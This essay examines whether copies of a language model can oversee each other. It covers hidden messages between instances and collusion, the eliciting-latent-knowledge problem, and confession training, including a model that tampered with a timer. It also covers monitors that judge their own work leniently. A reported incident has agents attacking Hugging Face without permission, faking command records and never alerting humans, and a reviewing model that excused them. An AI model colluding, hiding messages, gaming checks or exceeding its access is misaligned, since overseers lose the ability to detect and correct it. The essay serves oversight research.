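An agent that writes software might want future versions of its model to keep an aim that the developers would remove, and hide advice to those versions in the code. If a copy reviewing the code recognises the message and has the same aim, it serves that aim best by approving the code without reporting the message. The two instances don't have to agree on this beforehand, since each can work out what the other would want.

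Whether a copy that knows will report depends largely on what it and the agent want. Suppose the copy earns a reward of r for a correct report, and the agent's success is worth V to the copy. If the copy cares about nothing else, it reports when r is greater than V. If the agent only wanted a high score on its own task, that score is worth nothing to the copy, so V is zero and any reward is enough. If both want the same change in the world, V may be larger than any reward the developer can offer.

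*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work predicting this kind of collusion from powerful models. A monitor might withhold a report when it infers that a bad action came from another copy of itself and isn't part of a test. A developer can make withholding reports riskier by mixing planted misconduct into the work under review, since there may then be no other copy to protect. If the copy can't tell planted cases from real ones, its reporting rate on the planted cases is also an estimate of its rate on real ones. For example, a copy that reports all of 300 planted cases probably misses fewer than 1% of real ones.

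The copy may be able to tell misconduct planted by the developer from the agent's own. Some models can put a signal in a text that another instance will recognise, and cases written by the developer would lack that signal. Planting cases of the agent's own past misconduct would help, since those carry whatever signal the agent used at the time.

Copies with the same weights can also have different aims, because what a model pursues can depend heavily on its prompt, as it did for the GPT-4o trained on poisonous fish recipes. A copy that is told to look for hidden messages, and has no task of its own to finish, may behave differently from the agent. If the agent hides a failed test because it is under pressure to finish, its copy may still be candid. This is less reassuring if the agent hides things because of an aim that the model has in every role.

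The developer can also train the copy to report, but this changes its weights, so it is no longer an exact copy. It would probably lose little of what it knows about the agent, since a close relative of Llama could describe Llama's activations as well as Llama itself could. The developer could instead train one set of weights to be both agent and overseer, which keeps the two identical. In either case, somebody has to decide which reports to reward.

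### Rewarding answers that look right

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty of training a model to report what it knows. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner uses the model to choose actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. To predict this footage, the model must in some sense know about the tampering.

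In the usual example, the cameras film a diamond in a vault. The developer adds a reporter, a part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the training footage, answer the same questions, and reward the reporter when its answers match theirs.

Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A translator puts the predictor's information about the scene into plain language, while an imitator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. They give the same answer whenever the footage is accurate. But if a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator reports a theft and the imitator reports that the diamond is still there.

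If the footage is accurate for all 10,000 training questions, the translator and the imitator both score 10,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that the AI then has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner believes, and might as well choose at random. If the footage is misleading in 50 cases and the people don't notice, the translator scores 9,950 and the imitator still scores 10,000, so these mistakes train the model to deceive.

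Adding a simple rule to the reward doesn't solve this. An imitator's answers depend only on what a person can see, so one proposal was to reward answers that are harder to predict or that change more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. When the footage fits several possible states of the vault, the reporter can pick one by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers then vary as the rule requires without being any more truthful.

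The copy overseer acts as the reporter here, and undetectable messages are about the worst case for the person marking its answers. Without the key, that person sees an ordinary picture of a cat and has no reason to say it contains a message. If the copy truthfully reports a message, the person marks the answer wrong. Enough of this grading would teach a copy that knows about hidden messages to deny them.

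Developers can avoid teaching that lesson by asking only about cases where they know the answer, such as pictures in which they have hidden messages themselves. But this rewards a copy only for reporting what the developers hid. A copy that had merely learned to recognise the developers' tests would do as well in training as an honest copy, but unlike the honest copy, it would not report what the agent hid.

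Reports of cryptographic secrets are easier to check than reports of stolen diamonds. If a copy reports the string x behind O(111x), anyone can compute the function and confirm the report. A developer can therefore reward true reports without also rewarding false ones that sound plausible. But a copy's denial that it knows a secret can't be checked this way. If a copy knew of ten keys and reported six, all six reports would be confirmed, and nothing would show that it had withheld the other four.

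### Confessions with a separate reward

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, published in December 2025 by Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the main attempt so far to train a model to report on itself. After the model answers a request, a further message asks it for a confession, which is a separate report on which instructions applied, whether the answer followed them, and where the model was unsure what it should do.

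A grader scores the model's confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and also gets full marks for the admission. If a single reward covered both the answer and the confession, admitting to cheating could lower the model's total reward, and training would then favour concealment.

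In one test, a version of GPT-5 Thinking had to write code that would solve a problem impossibly fast. It tampered with the timer so that it showed no time passing, then explained this in its confession. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

That figure is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well and had nothing to confess. The share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed must be higher. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 4.4% of all cases would be 22% of the misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in half of them, the share would be about 9%. An overseer needs to know this share to judge how much to trust a confession once something has gone wrong.

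Joglekar and colleagues attribute many of the missed confessions to confusion rather than deceit. Sometimes the instructions were ambiguous, and sometimes the model didn't realise that it had broken them. A model that gives a false date it believes is correct will report that it told the truth. Better incentives don't help with these failures, and they don't help a model recall a trigger it can't name or describe a computation it has no words for either.

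The grader has the same weakness as the people watching the vault, because it can mark a confession as dishonest only if it knows what the model did. A model could in principle learn to confess only what the grader would have discovered anyway. Joglekar and colleagues rely on honesty being easier than lying, since a lie has to be invented and has to fit everything the grader can see. They offer some evidence for this. When they used a weak grader to reward the model's answers, the model learned to exploit that grader but kept admitting this in its confessions.

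This is encouraging for models that misbehave to earn a reward, for which V is zero, because a separate reward for confessing is then enough to make them confess. It is less clear how the method would affect a model that wanted to keep its secret for some other reason. Such a model would weigh the reward for confessing against the loss of whatever it was trying to achieve, and the tests gave models little reason of that kind to keep a secret.

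Confession training also avoids the objection that a trained overseer is no longer a copy, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession. The confession follows in the same conversation, so the model's context contains its instructions and earlier work, including any random string it wrote down.

### Leniency towards one's own work

However, continuing the same conversation has a drawback. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more favourably when it appears in the conversation as something they have just done. The researchers count confessions among the methods that put a model in this position, but they did not test confession training.

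The study compared three setups in which a model rated an action. In the first, the user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second, the action was in the model's own previous turn, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. In the third, the model acted and rated the action within a single response. The study tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included fixing software and handling a company's email. All ten showed the bias on at least one task, but not on every task.

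Khullar and colleagues could test which software fixes worked, so they measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failing one. The model did so 99% of the time when it rated fixes in a fresh conversation, 92% when it rated a fix from its own previous turn, and 89% when it rated a fix in the same response in which it wrote it.

The leniency raised the model's ratings of correct code a little and its ratings of incorrect code more, so the model got worse at telling the two apart. In another test, an attacker's instructions in the code files had led the model to write something unsafe. The model was up to five times more likely to approve the result when judging it as its own work.

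Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after disclosing them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

All of this can happen without any wish to conceal. Khullar and colleagues doubt that the effect has the same causes as deliberate collusion, but note that the result is similar because a bad action gets through.

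The most useful result for copy overseers is that telling a model outright that it had written something made little difference to how strictly it judged the work. The model was more lenient when the work appeared in its own turn, and most lenient when it really had just produced it. A copy that starts afresh is therefore likely to judge the agent's work more strictly than the agent would, even if it knows that they share weights.

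The results also suggest that putting the record of a run into the user's message, as a document for the copy to assess, would be safer than continuing the agent's conversation, which would give the copy everything the agent had, including its leniency. Developers also need to test a monitor on work it has just produced. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was weak or absent on fixed examples written by people or other models, so a test that used only those would make the monitor look better than it is.

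### Agents that did not report each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on tests of hacking skill, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The evaluation organisation METR later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had no permission to create, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, so most of them were dealing with copies of themselves. The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

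Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. They believed the program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face. OpenAI was not actually using any such check.

The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One concluded that it was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had stolen. A third refused another agent's request to email a dataset's owner, which it considered manipulation, and the other agent obeyed. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

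METR found no agent that alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Their reasons for not doing so were fairly mundane. One thought that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some treated the message board as the authority to inform. One agent that found a private key in some logs urgently asked the other agents to contain the leak.

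This incident counts against any plan that relies on copies coming forward unprompted, but it is limited evidence. Nobody had asked these agents to watch each other, and a model that doesn't volunteer a report may still answer truthfully when asked. The 1,300 transcripts also aren't independent tests, because the agents read each other's messages and followed each other's example.

It also makes the same-aims argument more plausible. Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had little reason to help the rest, yet many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail so that others could learn from the results. One coordinator pressed an agent to go ahead because this would "save hundreds". Many of these agents already believed they had no chance of passing, so they often had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher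 also noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, which may explain some of the behaviour.

Some agents also used cryptography, though not to hide anything. They began signing their messages after one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period METR studied. Their private keys must have come from their runs, so a copy with only the weights could not have signed messages as them.

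The agents did try to conceal their cheating, mainly from the automated scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked records of what a command did. All the cases METR found were small experiments, though it could have missed subtler ones. Because records can be faked, giving a copy the complete record is not a full remedy. Replaying the model can confirm that it wrote the recorded words, but not that the commands had the recorded effects. However, the agents described the tampering openly in their private reasoning, so a copy that read it would have known.

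### A model reviewing its own kind

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and METR's team had six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was behind about 5% of the attackers, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in one set came from it. For those 122, the arrangement was close to having a copy as overseer, with access to the agents' reasoning. It was not a clean test, because three human investigators chose the questions and checked some of the answers.

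In this role, the model sorted the agents' motives, found the faked records and picked out the passages that METR then examined. Other instances of the same model had joined the attack, so its reporting supports the view that a change of role matters.

But it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacker had submitted a malicious change to a private project at Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewing instance did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another instance to review the case, that instance suggested the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board.

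METR could not tell whether any of this was deliberate. It noticed no outright lies but said it might have missed some, and it worried that reading about collusion could encourage the model to collude. Ordinary unreliability explains much of the problem. The reviewers also overlooked large amounts of data and invented differences between datasets, and these mistakes didn't protect anyone. METR thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

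If a model from another company reviewed the same transcripts and made the same excuses for the attackers, the cause would probably be the long exposure to their reasoning. If it didn't, shared training would be a more likely explanation. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a fresh conversation removes much of a model's leniency, but their models rated single actions, while METR's reviewers read the attackers' own justification for each step.

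### How far training in honesty carries over

Most of these difficulties would shrink if developers could train a model to be honest in general. But training can cover only some situations, and a copy that encounters a real concealed message is probably in a situation the training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic. They put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases, but the tests didn't measure confessions.

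Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then trained it on new answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in audits of other situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

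Training on a quite different kind of conversation worked better. In these conversations, the assistant advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. This training also brought the rate down to about 1%, but with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

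In one experiment, training on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, without any examples of the model at work, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that it helps to teach a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Training a copy overseer only on planted messages would teach it to report planted messages, and its scores on those messages would improve whether or not it had become more honest. It seems better to train the copy on why overseers need the truth and use planted messages only as a test. Nobody has yet tried this with cryptographic secrets.

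Giving a copy a new role may not make it more trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. The good behaviour seems to depend partly on the Claude character, so a prompt that gives the copy a new name and job to separate it from the agent might also weaken the effect of its honesty training.

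Earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of principles, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values. A method that makes one company's model report honestly may therefore have a different effect on another's.

There is also evidence that training against deception can carry over well to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But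 Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can score, and they give eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example of a task that is much harder to supervise. Training a copy to report an undetectable message would also be hard to supervise, unless the developer planted the message.

Anthropic's broader experience has been less favourable. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success on benchmarks, since a model can stop deceiving people in every way that a benchmark covers and still deceive them in other ways.

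Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents at Hugging Face discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, but a copy reviewing later models may not find such discussions to read. Lindsey's team now prioritizes detecting misaligned thoughts in a model's activations, which doesn't depend on the model reporting them.
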